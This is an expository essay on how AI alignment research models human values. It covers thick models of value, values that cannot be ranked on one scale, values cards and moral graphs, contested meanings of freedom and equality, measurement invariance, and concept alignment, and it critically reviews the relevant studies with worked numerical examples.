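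Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from thick values, so a system that learns only the preferences will have difficulty predicting what people would endorse in a new situation. A developer could treat honesty and helpfulness as features of an answer and learn a weight for each, but recognising these features can itself take a lot of reasoning. Judging whether an answer is helpful, for example, requires estimating what the user is trying to do and whether the answer gets them closer to it.

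Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences mix values with other influences. When someone puts their career ahead of their relationships, the choice looks the same whether they are ambitious or under pressure from others. Economists sometimes try to correct for this by excluding choices that are influenced by addiction or made without full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what counts as addiction or full information requires a view about what is good for people, which can't be derived from the preferences themselves. They also point out that preference data leave out people's reasons. One person may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on it to protect human dignity. They could discuss these reasons and perhaps reach a position both accept, but a dataset of comparisons records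 only that they rank the options in opposite orders.

Edelman and colleagues don't think developers can solve the problem just by writing values down. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, and explaining only the concepts would all fit the instruction. The researchers propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values relate to each other. They compare these restrictions to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but leaves them free to choose what to say.

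A defender of preference data can answer that enough varied comparisons would reveal the same information. The two people who agreed about the first teenager would disagree about a teenager with violent parents, and a personalised reward model could learn this difference without asking them why. The case for asking people their reasons is therefore strongest when comparisons are scarce or the situation is new. Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles fall between the two approaches, because a language model guesses a person's reasons from their ratings.

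### Values that do not fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common measure. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may think that neither option is better and also that the two are not equally good.

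A small change to the options shows the difference. Call staying $S$ and moving $M$, and let $M^+$ be moving with an extra $100 a year. The person clearly prefers $M^+$ to $M$. If $S$ and $M$ were exactly as good as each other, the extra money would settle the matter in favour of moving, but many people who were torn before would still be torn. No single score can represent this. A tie between $S$ and each of the other two options would require

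$$r(S) = r(M) \quad \text{and} \quad r(S) = r(M^+)$$

which contradicts $r(M^+) > r(M)$. Whatever score a reward model gives $S$, it must rank $S$ above or below at least one of the others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical studies which found that people's preferences do have such gaps.

They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, such as political freedom or material security. The person then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as possible, perhaps differently in different contexts, and may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person decides. An AI system that kept these stages separate could recognise that a user faces a hard choice, whereas a system with a single score might push the user towards whichever option scored higher.

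Annotators who have no real preference are hard to identify from inconsistent answers alone. Someone torn between two things that matter deeply to them may also choose one answer today and the other next week. Two people torn in this way could share all their values and still give different answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score works in narrow settings such as grocery shopping, travel planning or maths homework, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Such settings probably cover much of what people ask chatbots to do. For more general AI assistants, they would align the AI with standards that the people affected have negotiated, rather than with preferences.

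### From an interview to a values card

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, turned the idea into a working procedure. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might want a place that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

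To make a value specific, they record what a person pays attention to when choosing by it. In their example, three people would all say they value honesty, but one attends to how strong the evidence for a claim is, another to how the listener might misunderstand it, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are. Philosophers have long argued over whether people who praise freedom or equality mean the same thing.

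Participants in the study chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who spends all his time on the computer and won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used at the US Capitol.

A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant offered a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing it protects. It could also ask for a story from the participant's life, or ask about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. The chatbot left out considerations that were only means to an end and wrote up the rest as a values card, with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to pay attention to. Participants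 could ask for changes, and 97% of them arrived at a card.

Klingefjord and colleagues use the abortion question to show what this adds. The considerations in the last column came from participants.

| Rule or slogan | Value in a word or two | What the chatbot should consider |
|---|---|---|
| "Pro-choice" | Freedom, agency | Whether it can encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and suggest actions that affirm her autonomy |
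| Follow the word of the religious leader | Authority, tradition | Whether it can help her find people with more wisdom and life experience, and see her life through the eyes of someone older |

The slogans conflict, but one reply could satisfy everything in the last column. ChatGPT could help the girl think of an older person she trusts, suggest that she talk to them, and leave the decision to her.

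### Building the moral graph

The researchers asked participants which values were wiser, rather than simply letting them vote for their favourite cards. They argue that values depend on context and that people's values improve with experience, so an average would discard what the most experienced people have learned. They define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other one there. The wiser value might capture what was really important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters.

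A language model grouped cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to the other. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. Where most participants agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one. They call the resulting network a moral graph. In the parenting case, one arrow runs from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The parent in that story had wanted discipline because it gives a child a sense of achievement, and comes to think that curiosity is a better way to give the child that sense.

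Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them, to find the wisest card for each context. A card ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked cards. Suppose ten people judge card A wiser than card B, and four judge card D wiser than card A. A has more direct votes, but PageRank puts D first because A passes on to D the standing it gained from B. This ranking assumes that the ten people who favoured A over B would also accept D over A, and the researchers say this assumption needs more research.

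They wanted this kind of ranking so that people with relevant experience could have more influence without anyone choosing the experts in advance. To test it, they found 60 interviews in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. As more votes came in, the card rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. But the same interviews produced 19 other cards, and a fuller test would check whether those rose too.

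### Participants' ratings and agreement between parties

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific to match the country's population by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. The researchers don't yet know whether the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

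In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and those who had started with slogans were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else. The researchers also ran two comparison exercises, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's. On every question about legitimacy, participants in the moral graph study rated their process higher than Pol.is participants rated theirs.

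The researchers also showed participants their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their card's position was fair. In an appendix, the researchers describe this figure as the share of people who endorsed the wiser card ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because a participant can think the position is fair and still prefer their own card.

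Most of the evidence on political parties comes from *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute, where Klingefjord and Edelman work, published it in October 2023, and OpenAI paid for the study. Republicans and Democrats started from slightly different values, but the report describes many cases where they agreed that a third value was wiser than either. Of the 71 arrows with enough votes to consider, the researchers dropped only 2 because participants disagreed about the direction. The Institute concludes that disagreement about values is at least partly an illusion, which arises when people mistake slogans for values.

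These results are weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than they appear. The researchers counted an instance whenever they found one Republican and one Democrat who had voted for different cards and who both judged a third card wiser than their own. With three stories per participant, the study also collected at most 1,500 judgments, an average of at most 15 per arrow in the final graph. Even if half of the voters were Republicans, each arrow would have only seven or eight Republican judgments on average, too few to show what Republicans in general think.

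The figure of 2 out of 71 also depends on which cards participants compared. The language model had already grouped cards that looked like better and worse versions of the same thing. Participants may never have seen a story comparing values with less in common, although people seem most likely to disagree about those.

### How the interview can shape the answers

Klingefjord and colleagues publish the full interview with the participant whose opening message on the abortion question they rated most ideological. She wrote that the girl should not have an abortion because life is sacred, the baby has a soul, and it would be murder. The chatbot asked about her own experience. She recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said that her faith had matured since then. After more questions, the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made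 her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said yes. It then offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

She agreed, provided the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. She objected again and finally accepted it "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview.

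The card omits her first concern, that abortion kills someone. Klingefjord and colleagues treat "abortion is murder" as a slogan with a personal value underneath, but it is also a claim about whose life counts, and for many opponents of abortion that is the whole issue. If the interview removes this claim, the conflict shrinks partly because the subject has changed. The card also omits her condition that the user be a Christian. She accepted the card after hearing that it wouldn't apply to everyone, although the project aims for a single model that people across parties and cultures will consider wise.

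The software also encourages convergence by merging similar cards. Before showing participants a new card, it searches for an existing one that might express the same value. If it finds a match, participants see the existing card and say how well it represents what they care about. This avoids duplicates, and 95% of participants later said that their merged card represented them well. But after a long and polite conversation, many people will accept a card that is only roughly right, which makes the group look more alike.

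Participants may have formed some of these values during the interview, much as people form preferences while answering a survey. The institute reports that 71% of participants said the process clarified their thinking. They may have discovered what they already cared about, or the chatbot may have helped them settle on something new. Researchers could learn more by repeating the interview a few weeks later with the chatbot's questions reworded and checking whether people arrive at the same card.

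A related worry is that the reasons people give may not drive their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some psychologists believe this, but reply that reasons can justify an action without causing it. This is sensible if an AI system should act on what people can defend. But it means interviews may reveal the values people can justify, which may differ from those that guide what they do or reward.

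The question about wisdom raises a similar problem, because the researchers told GPT-4 to write each story so that the change looked like a gain in wisdom. A reader who agrees that a parent became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity might also agree with a story about a parent who learns that a curious child needs discipline too. Klingefjord and colleagues defend the stories by comparing them to public deliberation, in which people judge better once they have heard the reasoning behind a position. They admit that the method is open to bias from the language model and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real accounts from participants' own conversations instead. Researchers could also measure the effect by giving half the participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change.

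### Agreement on a card and agreement on an answer

The institute accepts in its report that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, and that Republicans and Democrats kept their different views on abortion. It reports that they did agree on the more abstract question of what the model should take into account.

A chatbot still has to give a particular answer. Even if everyone agrees that it should help the girl find someone with more life experience, one person may have her pastor in mind and another a counsellor at an abortion clinic. If she then asks for the address of the nearest clinic, the card doesn't settle whether the chatbot should give it to her.

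One of the study's results suggests that the cards may be too general to settle such cases. Participants saw cards from all three questions and picked the ones that would be wise to use for theirs. They chose cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are too broad for anyone to object to. A card that suits both a question about abortion and one about rioters' weapons may not give much guidance on either. However, the software had selected cards similar to each participant's own, which may have hidden some of the difference.

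When a conflict remains because participants can't find a value that balances two others, Klingefjord and colleagues leave out the arrow and let the model use its discretion. They say this happened about 4% of the time. They also expect some questions to be power struggles that no wiser value can resolve, and for those they suggest separate models for different people, or a vote. The institute expects people to become less satisfied once a moral graph has real consequences that some of them dislike.

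Researchers could test whether Republicans and Democrats who agree on a card also agree on how to apply it. They would write several replies that all follow the card and ask members of both parties to choose between them. If both parties chose the same replies, the card would have captured something they share. If they split along party lines, the interviews would have moved the disagreement from the value to how to apply it. The institute also planned to check whether people feel that replies based on the cards represent their values as they meant them.

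### Models trained on explicit values

Klingefjord and colleagues describe how developers could train a model on a moral graph but leave the training for later work. At each point in a conversation, a developer would identify the context and look up the highest-ranked card for it. People or a language model would then rate possible replies by how well each one follows the card, and training could continue as in ordinary RLHF. Human judgment would still matter, but raters would answer a narrower question than which reply they prefer.

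There seem to be no published results for a model trained on the graph from the 500 Americans. The closest model is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that marks parts of its replies with the considerations behind them. It learned from artificial conversations in which a language model reasoned about what deserved attention in each situation, so it can't show whether values gathered from people improve a chatbot. Its documentation reports no evaluation. Klingefjord planned an academic paper and a test with crowdworkers in *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for the fine-tuning project, but the final report on the grant gives no results.

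In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still described thick models of value as mostly theoretical. They said it was an open question whether the values people express in such interviews can reliably guide AI agents in ways users would endorse.

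## Do people mean the same thing by freedom and equality?

Interviews can show what people mean by a word such as "freedom", but most alignment research doesn't examine meaning that closely. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) sampled papers on aligning models with values and found that 79% neither defined nor described "values", yet 90% treated values as measurable, most often through people's preferences. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reports similar vagueness about "fairness" and "safety". Researchers who don't say what they mean by a value can easily miss that their annotators mean different things by it.

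### Weight, meaning and scope

People who disagree about a value may differ in how much weight they give it, what they think it means, or which situations they think it applies to.

Psychologists have paid most attention to how much weight people give each value. In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), Rokeach argued that the main political ideologies differ in how highly they rank just two values, freedom and equality. In this model, socialists rank both highly and fascists rank both low, while communists put equality far above freedom and conservatives do the reverse. Rokeach checked the model by counting how often various values appeared in political writings. Freedom came first and equality near the bottom in a book by the American conservative Barry Goldwater, and the order was reversed in Lenin's writings.

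Measuring how much weight someone gives to freedom or equality depends on a view about what the words mean. Anyone who counts mentions of freedom in Lenin's writing has to decide whether to include passages about freeing workers from their employers. In his surveys, Rokeach printed a short explanation beside each value, such as "independence, free choice" for freedom and "brotherhood, equal opportunity for all" for equality. But someone who thinks of equality as equal incomes could rank either Rokeach's version or their own, and the ranking wouldn't show which they had done.

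*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) mathematically separates what a value means from how much weight a person gives it. A "grounding function" represents the meaning by scoring every option on how far it promotes each value. A person's "value system" then combines those scores, weighting each value by how much it matters to that person.

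Their example is a driver with two routes and two values, efficiency and sustainability. The short route through a congested city scores −1.8 for efficiency (time) and −2.0 for sustainability (fuel). The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so the driver takes the highway. If efficiency counts three times as much, the city route totals −7.4 and the highway −7.5, so the driver takes the city route.

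A difference in meaning can produce the same switch. Suppose another driver also counts efficiency twice but judges sustainability by how much land a road takes up, scoring the city route −1.0 and the highway −1.5. The totals are then −4.6 and −5.7, so this driver takes the city route too. Scope could also matter, since a driver who normally cares about fuel may ignore it when taking a sick relative to hospital. An observer who saw only the route could not tell which of the three explanations was right.

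Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people mean roughly the same thing by each value, because the weights people give to values are hard to compare if they understand those values differently. They accept that this assumption can fail. Fairness, for instance, may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of the workload to another.

### Whose freedom, from what, to do what

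Philosophers have offered reasons to expect such failures. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people will always dispute the proper use of some words, including "art", "democracy" and "social justice". People who call something a democracy usually mean it as praise. Democracy also has several parts, such as elections, equal status and active citizens, and people can reasonably disagree about which part matters most. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use. Gallie thought these were real disputes, in which people give each other good reasons even though none settles the matter for everyone.

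The phrase "AI alignment" may also mean different things to different people. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), researchers use it for several ideals, and the shared, technical-sounding name hides disagreements about what AI should be like.

The best-known distinction between kinds of freedom comes from Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). People have negative liberty to the extent that others leave them alone to act, and positive liberty to the extent that they are their own masters. Berlin thought the positive concept was dangerous because rulers could coerce people in the name of what those people would want if they were more rational.

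MacCallum replied in *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967) that there is only one concept of freedom, which is always the freedom of someone, from something, to do or become something. On this account, people who argue about freedom disagree about who counts, what counts as an obstacle, or which actions matter.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether an online forum should remove abusive posts. One answer argues for keeping them and another for removing them. Two annotators, Felix and Nora, both rank freedom above every other value, but Felix prefers the first answer and Nora prefers the second.

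| | Felix | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of whom? | Anyone who posts | People whom the abuse targets |
| From what? | Removal by moderators | Intimidation by other users |
| To do what? | Say what they like | Take part in the discussion |

Berlin's labels don't separate Felix's and Nora's views very well. Felix's is plainly negative, but Nora's could be too, if she thinks of abuse as interference. MacCallum's formula shows more exactly where they differ. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) makes the related point that, in moderation, freedom of expression may conflict with protection from harm for one user and support respect for another.

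### Equality of what

People who support equality can mean different things by it, because they can disagree about what should be equal. In the lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen considered a person with a disability who needs more money than others to get around. If everyone has the same income, this person can do less with it. If the aim is to make everyone equally satisfied, a disabled person who happens to be cheerful may get no extra help. Sen proposed that society equalise basic capabilities, meaning what people are able to do, such as move about, eat properly and take part in community life.

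This version of equality is close to Nora's version of freedom. Someone who ranked equality first and understood it as Sen does might remove the abusive posts for the same reason Nora would. So people can use different words for the same concern, as well as one word for different concerns.

In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) extend this kind of analysis to justice. They compare six conceptions by asking who is owed what, and on what basis. They then imagine how each conception would change COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. A market conception would put a price on release, much as bail already does. A socialist one would start with what detention takes away, such as the chance to work and keep a home. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka note that their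 map covers only some, mostly Western, accounts. It also describes conceptions that philosophers have defended, and ordinary annotators may not disagree in the same ways.

### How one missing feature reverses a value

The example of Felix and Nora can show what goes wrong when a developer codes freedom in only one way. Suppose a learning system scores each answer on a feature called "freedom", which measures how much the answer leaves users alone. The answer that keeps the posts scores one point higher than the answer that removes them. The system gives each annotator a weight for this feature and predicts their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

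Over many questions like this one, Felix chooses to keep the posts 88% of the time, which gives him a weight of 2 on freedom. Nora does so 12% of the time, which gives her −2. The system therefore infers that Nora dislikes freedom, even though she ranks it first.

The mistake carries over to new questions. If a forum's owners want to delete criticism of themselves, the system predicts that Nora will support keeping the criticism only 12% of the time. She actually supports keeping it 88% of the time, because deleting it would shut people out of the discussion. If the developer adds an equal number of these choices to the training data, Nora keeps posts half the time overall, and her estimated weight on freedom settles at 0. The system then models her as indifferent to freedom instead of opposed to it.

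A second feature fixes this by measuring how much an answer lets people take part. The table shows the score of the answer that keeps the posts minus the score of the answer that removes them.

| What the posts contain | Non-interference | Participation | Felix keeps | Nora keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of other users | +1 | −1 | 88% | 12% |
| Criticism of the owners | +1 | +1 | 88% | 88% |

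Let Nora's weights on the two features be $w_n$ and $w_p$. Her choices about abuse and about criticism give

$$w_n - w_p = -2 \quad \text{and} \quad w_n + w_p = 2$$

so $w_n = 0$ and $w_p = 2$. The same calculation for Felix gives $w_n = 2$ and $w_p = 0$. They care equally strongly, but about different things.

The extra feature would not have helped without the extra question. From the choices about abuse alone, the developer can infer only that $w_n - w_p = -2$, which fits both a person who cares about participation and one who enjoys seeing moderators delete things. Developers therefore need some questions where the two meanings lead to different answers and some where they lead to the same answer.

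They also have to think of including participation. A method such as variational preference learning could separate Felix from Nora without anyone naming the features, because it learns whatever numbers predict each person's choices. But neither approach can show from choices alone that Nora thinks of participation as freedom, because a person who called it equality or kindness would make the same choices. Someone has to ask her what she means by freedom, for example in an interview that produces a values card.

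### What people have in mind when they rate a value

Some psychologists have asked people for examples of values. These examples, called "value instantiations", are concrete situations or actions that someone treats as instances of a value, such as sharing housework equally for equality. Hanel, Maio and colleagues collected examples from 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom (*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, 2018). The typical examples differed between countries and also varied a good deal within each country.

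In a follow-up, 677 participants could match examples to the right values even when the examples came only from people in another country. Hanel and colleagues conclude that people in different countries may share the abstract idea of a value but picture different behaviour. This is good evidence that most people would understand what Nora means by freedom, but it doesn't show that they would consider her examples important, since a person can recognise an example of a value and still think it marginal.

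In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (2009), Maio, Hahn and colleagues found that people behaved in a more egalitarian way after considering a typical example of equality than after considering an unusual one. An annotator who has just judged an answer about race may therefore apply equality more firmly to the next question than one who has just judged an answer about left-handedness, even if both care about equality to the same degree.

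People also disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X (formerly Twitter) for how strongly they expressed 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory. Each person rated 30 posts, and a typical post had six raters. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. All its raters agreed that it strongly expressed concern for all people, which covers equality, and that it did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

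The researchers measured agreement by correlating two people's rankings of the 19 values for the same post. The average correlation was 0.20. Participants had been trained on what the values meant and had passed a short test, so ignorance of the definitions is unlikely to explain the low correlation.

The measure exaggerates the disagreement, as Epstein and colleagues point out. If two people each see just one value in a post, and not the same one, they agree that the other 17 values are absent, but their correlation is still −0.05. If neither sees any values, the researchers have to leave the pair out, even though the two agree completely.

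Some of the disagreement appears to be lasting. Epstein and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the consensus, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.29 with individual ratings. When the predictions also used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, the correlation rose modestly, to 0.33. Without repeated ratings, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining disagreement is error.

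For eight of the 19 values, people who held a value more strongly were also more likely to see it in a post. These included two kinds of self-direction, the values closest to freedom in the set. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. A similar pattern could arise if some people tend to give high ratings both to their own values and to the posts, although the analysis controlled for each person's other values, which should remove part of that effect. If people do project their values, how much they care about freedom is not fully independent of what they take it to mean, and those who care most about it may see it at stake in more situations.

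Older versions of a widely used questionnaire on moral views had a single scale for fairness, so a person who wanted equal shares and a person who wanted shares to match effort could both score highly. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) replaced that scale in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Across 25 populations, they found that answers about equality, such as whether everyone should earn the same, formed a separate group from answers about proportionality, such as whether harder workers should earn more. Atari told PsyPost, in *Decoding morality across cultures*, that support for moral values also varies between cultures. The distinction between equality and proportionality matters even within one culture, because an annotator's choice of "the fairer answer" doesn't show which kind of fairness they used.

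### Testing whether a question measures the same thing

Before researchers compare groups on a value, they can test for measurement invariance, the property that a question measures the same thing in every group that answers it. They need several questions about the value and usually assume that a person's answer to each one follows a straight line:

$$\text{answer} = a + b \times \text{strength of the value} + \text{error}$$

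Here $b$ is how closely the question tracks the value, and $a$ is the answer a person with a strength of zero would tend to give. Researchers test in three stages. They first check that the same questions belong together in every group, then require each question to have the same $b$ in every group, and finally require the same $a$ as well. At each stage they look at how much worse the model fits the data. Under one common rule, they reject the requirement if a standard measure of fit, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.01.

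If the first two stages succeed, researchers can compare across groups how a value relates to other things, such as voting. They also need the third stage to succeed before they can compare the value's average strength. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire in 20 countries. The first two stages succeeded but the third failed, so a difference between two countries' average ratings might come from the questions rather than the values.

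The test finds questions where the gap between groups differs from the gap on the other questions. Suppose two groups give the same average answers to four questions about equality but differ by a point on a fifth. The test will flag the fifth question, and researchers can check its translation. But if one group answers a point higher on all five because people there tend to agree with whatever they read, the gap is the same on every question. The groups can then pass the test, and the extra point looks like a stronger commitment to equality.

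A questionnaire can also pass because it measures the same wrong thing in every group. Research on collectivism, the tendency to put relationships and group obligations ahead of personal wishes, may have had a version of this problem for 30 years.

### Warmth and duty in collectivism surveys

Scholars of East Asia expected people there to score higher on collectivism than people in the West. *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (2026), by Talhelm, Wei and colleagues, describes a review of 76 studies that found no reliable difference. Some researchers blamed habits of answering, such as agreeing with most statements. Others thought people compare themselves with their neighbours, so an American may report being collectivist because other Americans seem less so.

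Talhelm and colleagues accept that there is evidence for both explanations but think the main problem was the concept. Dolan (2026) reports in *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* that they argue the surveys mixed general warmth towards people with duties in close relationships. Westerners tend to agree more with statements about enjoying time with others, and East Asians with statements about keeping ageing parents at home. If Americans average 5 on warmth and 3 on duty, and Chinese respondents average 4 on both, the two groups get the same total. Researchers could use an invariance test to flag these questions, because the groups differ in opposite directions on warmth and duty, but not to determine which questions measured collectivism.

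Specialists were confused too. According to Dolan, the researchers asked 40 scholars who had published in a leading journal on culture to guess whether Americans or East Asians would agree more with each of 14 statements about warmth, or whether the two groups would agree about equally. The most popular guess was right for only two of the statements. But 95% guessed correctly for a statement about duty.

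The new scale covers specific duties and openness to strangers. In one question, a good friend harshly blames a student for a bad exam result, and participants say whether they would look for more supportive friends. Among 12,247 people in 100 cultures, mostly students, average scores in East Asia and the West differed by more than one standard deviation. If the difference were exactly one standard deviation and scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring region would outscore a random person from the other about 76% of the time. Scores on the new scale had little relation to scores on eight well-known older scales, and the average relation was slightly negative.

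Accepting the new scale only because it found the difference that scholars expected would be circular. Its ability to predict behaviour is better evidence. ResponseSource's *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, a press release, reports that the scale predicted the share of people living alone and blood donations to family or strangers better than older measures did. But some of this behaviour may reflect housing costs or how hospitals collect blood. *Ecological and Psychosocial Uniqueness of Collectivist Practices Versus Mindsets* (2026) treats practices such as living in extended families as distinct from collectivist attitudes.

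Concrete questions can also mislead. In one case, Talhelm expected people with strong duties to friends to be more willing to lend money to a friend who asked, but they were less willing. In later conversations, people from these cultures described many times they had given money to friends or family, usually without being asked directly. The question therefore didn't describe how they usually fulfilled this duty.

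Warmth and duty would be just as easy to confuse in a chatbot's training data. If a developer tried to respect collectivist users by rewarding friendly answers about community, Americans might like the model more than the intended users would.

### Equality at home and at work

A person may also apply one value differently from one setting to another. Relational models theory, which *How Does Type of Moral Responsibility Affect the Extent of the Moral Circle?* (2025) uses to study moral responsibility, describes four basic ways people deal with each other: sharing freely, following a ranking, keeping things even, and exchanging in proportion to what each person puts in. Someone might keep things even at home by giving each child the same pocket money, and still think the best salesperson deserves the biggest bonus.

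Some of the most direct evidence that one person applies different norms of equality in different parts of life comes from interviews. For *What's Fair?* (1981), Hochschild talked at length with 28 people, both rich and poor, in New Haven, Connecticut. They mostly applied norms of equality at home, at school and in politics, but accepted unequal rewards in the economy. The sample is too small and local to show how common this pattern is, and the participants were describing their views, not dividing anything. Researchers could test the pattern better by asking the same people to divide the same sum among siblings, colleagues and strangers, then repeating the questions later to check that their answers are stable.

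Ignoring scope can make a person look undecided to a developer when they have a fairly clear view in each setting. Suppose a person prefers advice to split things equally in 90% of questions about families and 20% of questions about work. With equal numbers of each, a model with a single weight for equality would predict 55% for both. Adding the setting as a feature would correct this, but it wouldn't explain why the setting matters. The person may think that equality doesn't apply at work, or that it does but rewarding effort deserves more weight there.

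Another approach is to start with the setting and find out which values matter in it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a three-step framework from Liscio and colleagues, in which researchers identify the values relevant to a decision, estimate how each person ranks them, and combine the rankings. For the first step, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) developed a method called *Axies*. Annotators read people's written opinions on one topic and note the values they find, while software helps choose texts that differ from those already seen. Pairs of annotators then merge their lists.

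Six annotators tried the method on opinions about Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy. Two policy experts and 52 crowdworkers then judged the lists. The researchers found that the values were specific to each topic, consistent between annotators and easy to understand. A narrower topic leaves less room for different meanings. In an argument about lockdowns, for example, freedom is mostly the freedom to go out and meet people. But some differences remain, since a person at high risk from the virus might say that the lockdown gives them freedom by making it safe to go to the shops.

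### Learning concepts and values together

People make sense of a situation through more than words, so developers may misread a choice even if nobody has mentioned freedom. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that an AI system must work out how a person understands a situation before it can infer what that person values.

In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery's courtyard only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

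Rane and colleagues instead infer goals and concepts together:

$$P(\text{goals, concepts} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goals, concepts}) \times P(\text{goals, concepts})$$

Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know about the door or not. Three of the four combinations would send her to the fast-food restaurant, and in one of those three she prefers the bakery. So the probability that she prefers the bakery is one in three, while the first observer would have put it at zero. If she later walks into a branch of the bakery that opens onto the street, the only combination that fits both trips is that she prefers the bakery and didn't know about the door.

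Simulated people found their way through small mazes with similar shortcuts. In the hardest case, a simulated person who had not noticed the shortcuts reached their preferred goal on only one of three trips. A standard method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. When 100 human participants watched the same routes, their judgments were much closer to the joint method's.

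A developer could treat Felix and Nora the same way, by allowing for several meanings of freedom and jointly inferring what each person means by it and how much weight they give it. The analogy is limited because Alice is wrong about the door and would change her route if someone told her, but nobody can correct Nora's idea of freedom by pointing out a fact of that kind.

### When a difference in meaning is a difference in values

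Some differences in concepts have nothing to do with values. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes young children who think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one containing the same amount. A child and an adult may both want equal shares and still quarrel over the glasses, but the quarrel should end once the child understands volume.

Other disputes are merely verbal. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers suggests testing for this by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Felix and Nora still disagree without the word "freedom", because he wants the abusive posts to stay up and she wants them gone. Their difference in meaning is therefore also a difference in values. We can say that they give freedom the same weight but mean different things by it or, in finer terms, that they mean the same things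 by non-interference and participation but weigh them differently.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking annotators three questions about the same pair of answers. The table shows how two people's replies would compare if they disagreed for only one reason.

| Question | Only the word | A matter of fact | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer better protects freedom? | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
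| Which answer would lead more people to take part? | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Which answer do you prefer? | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

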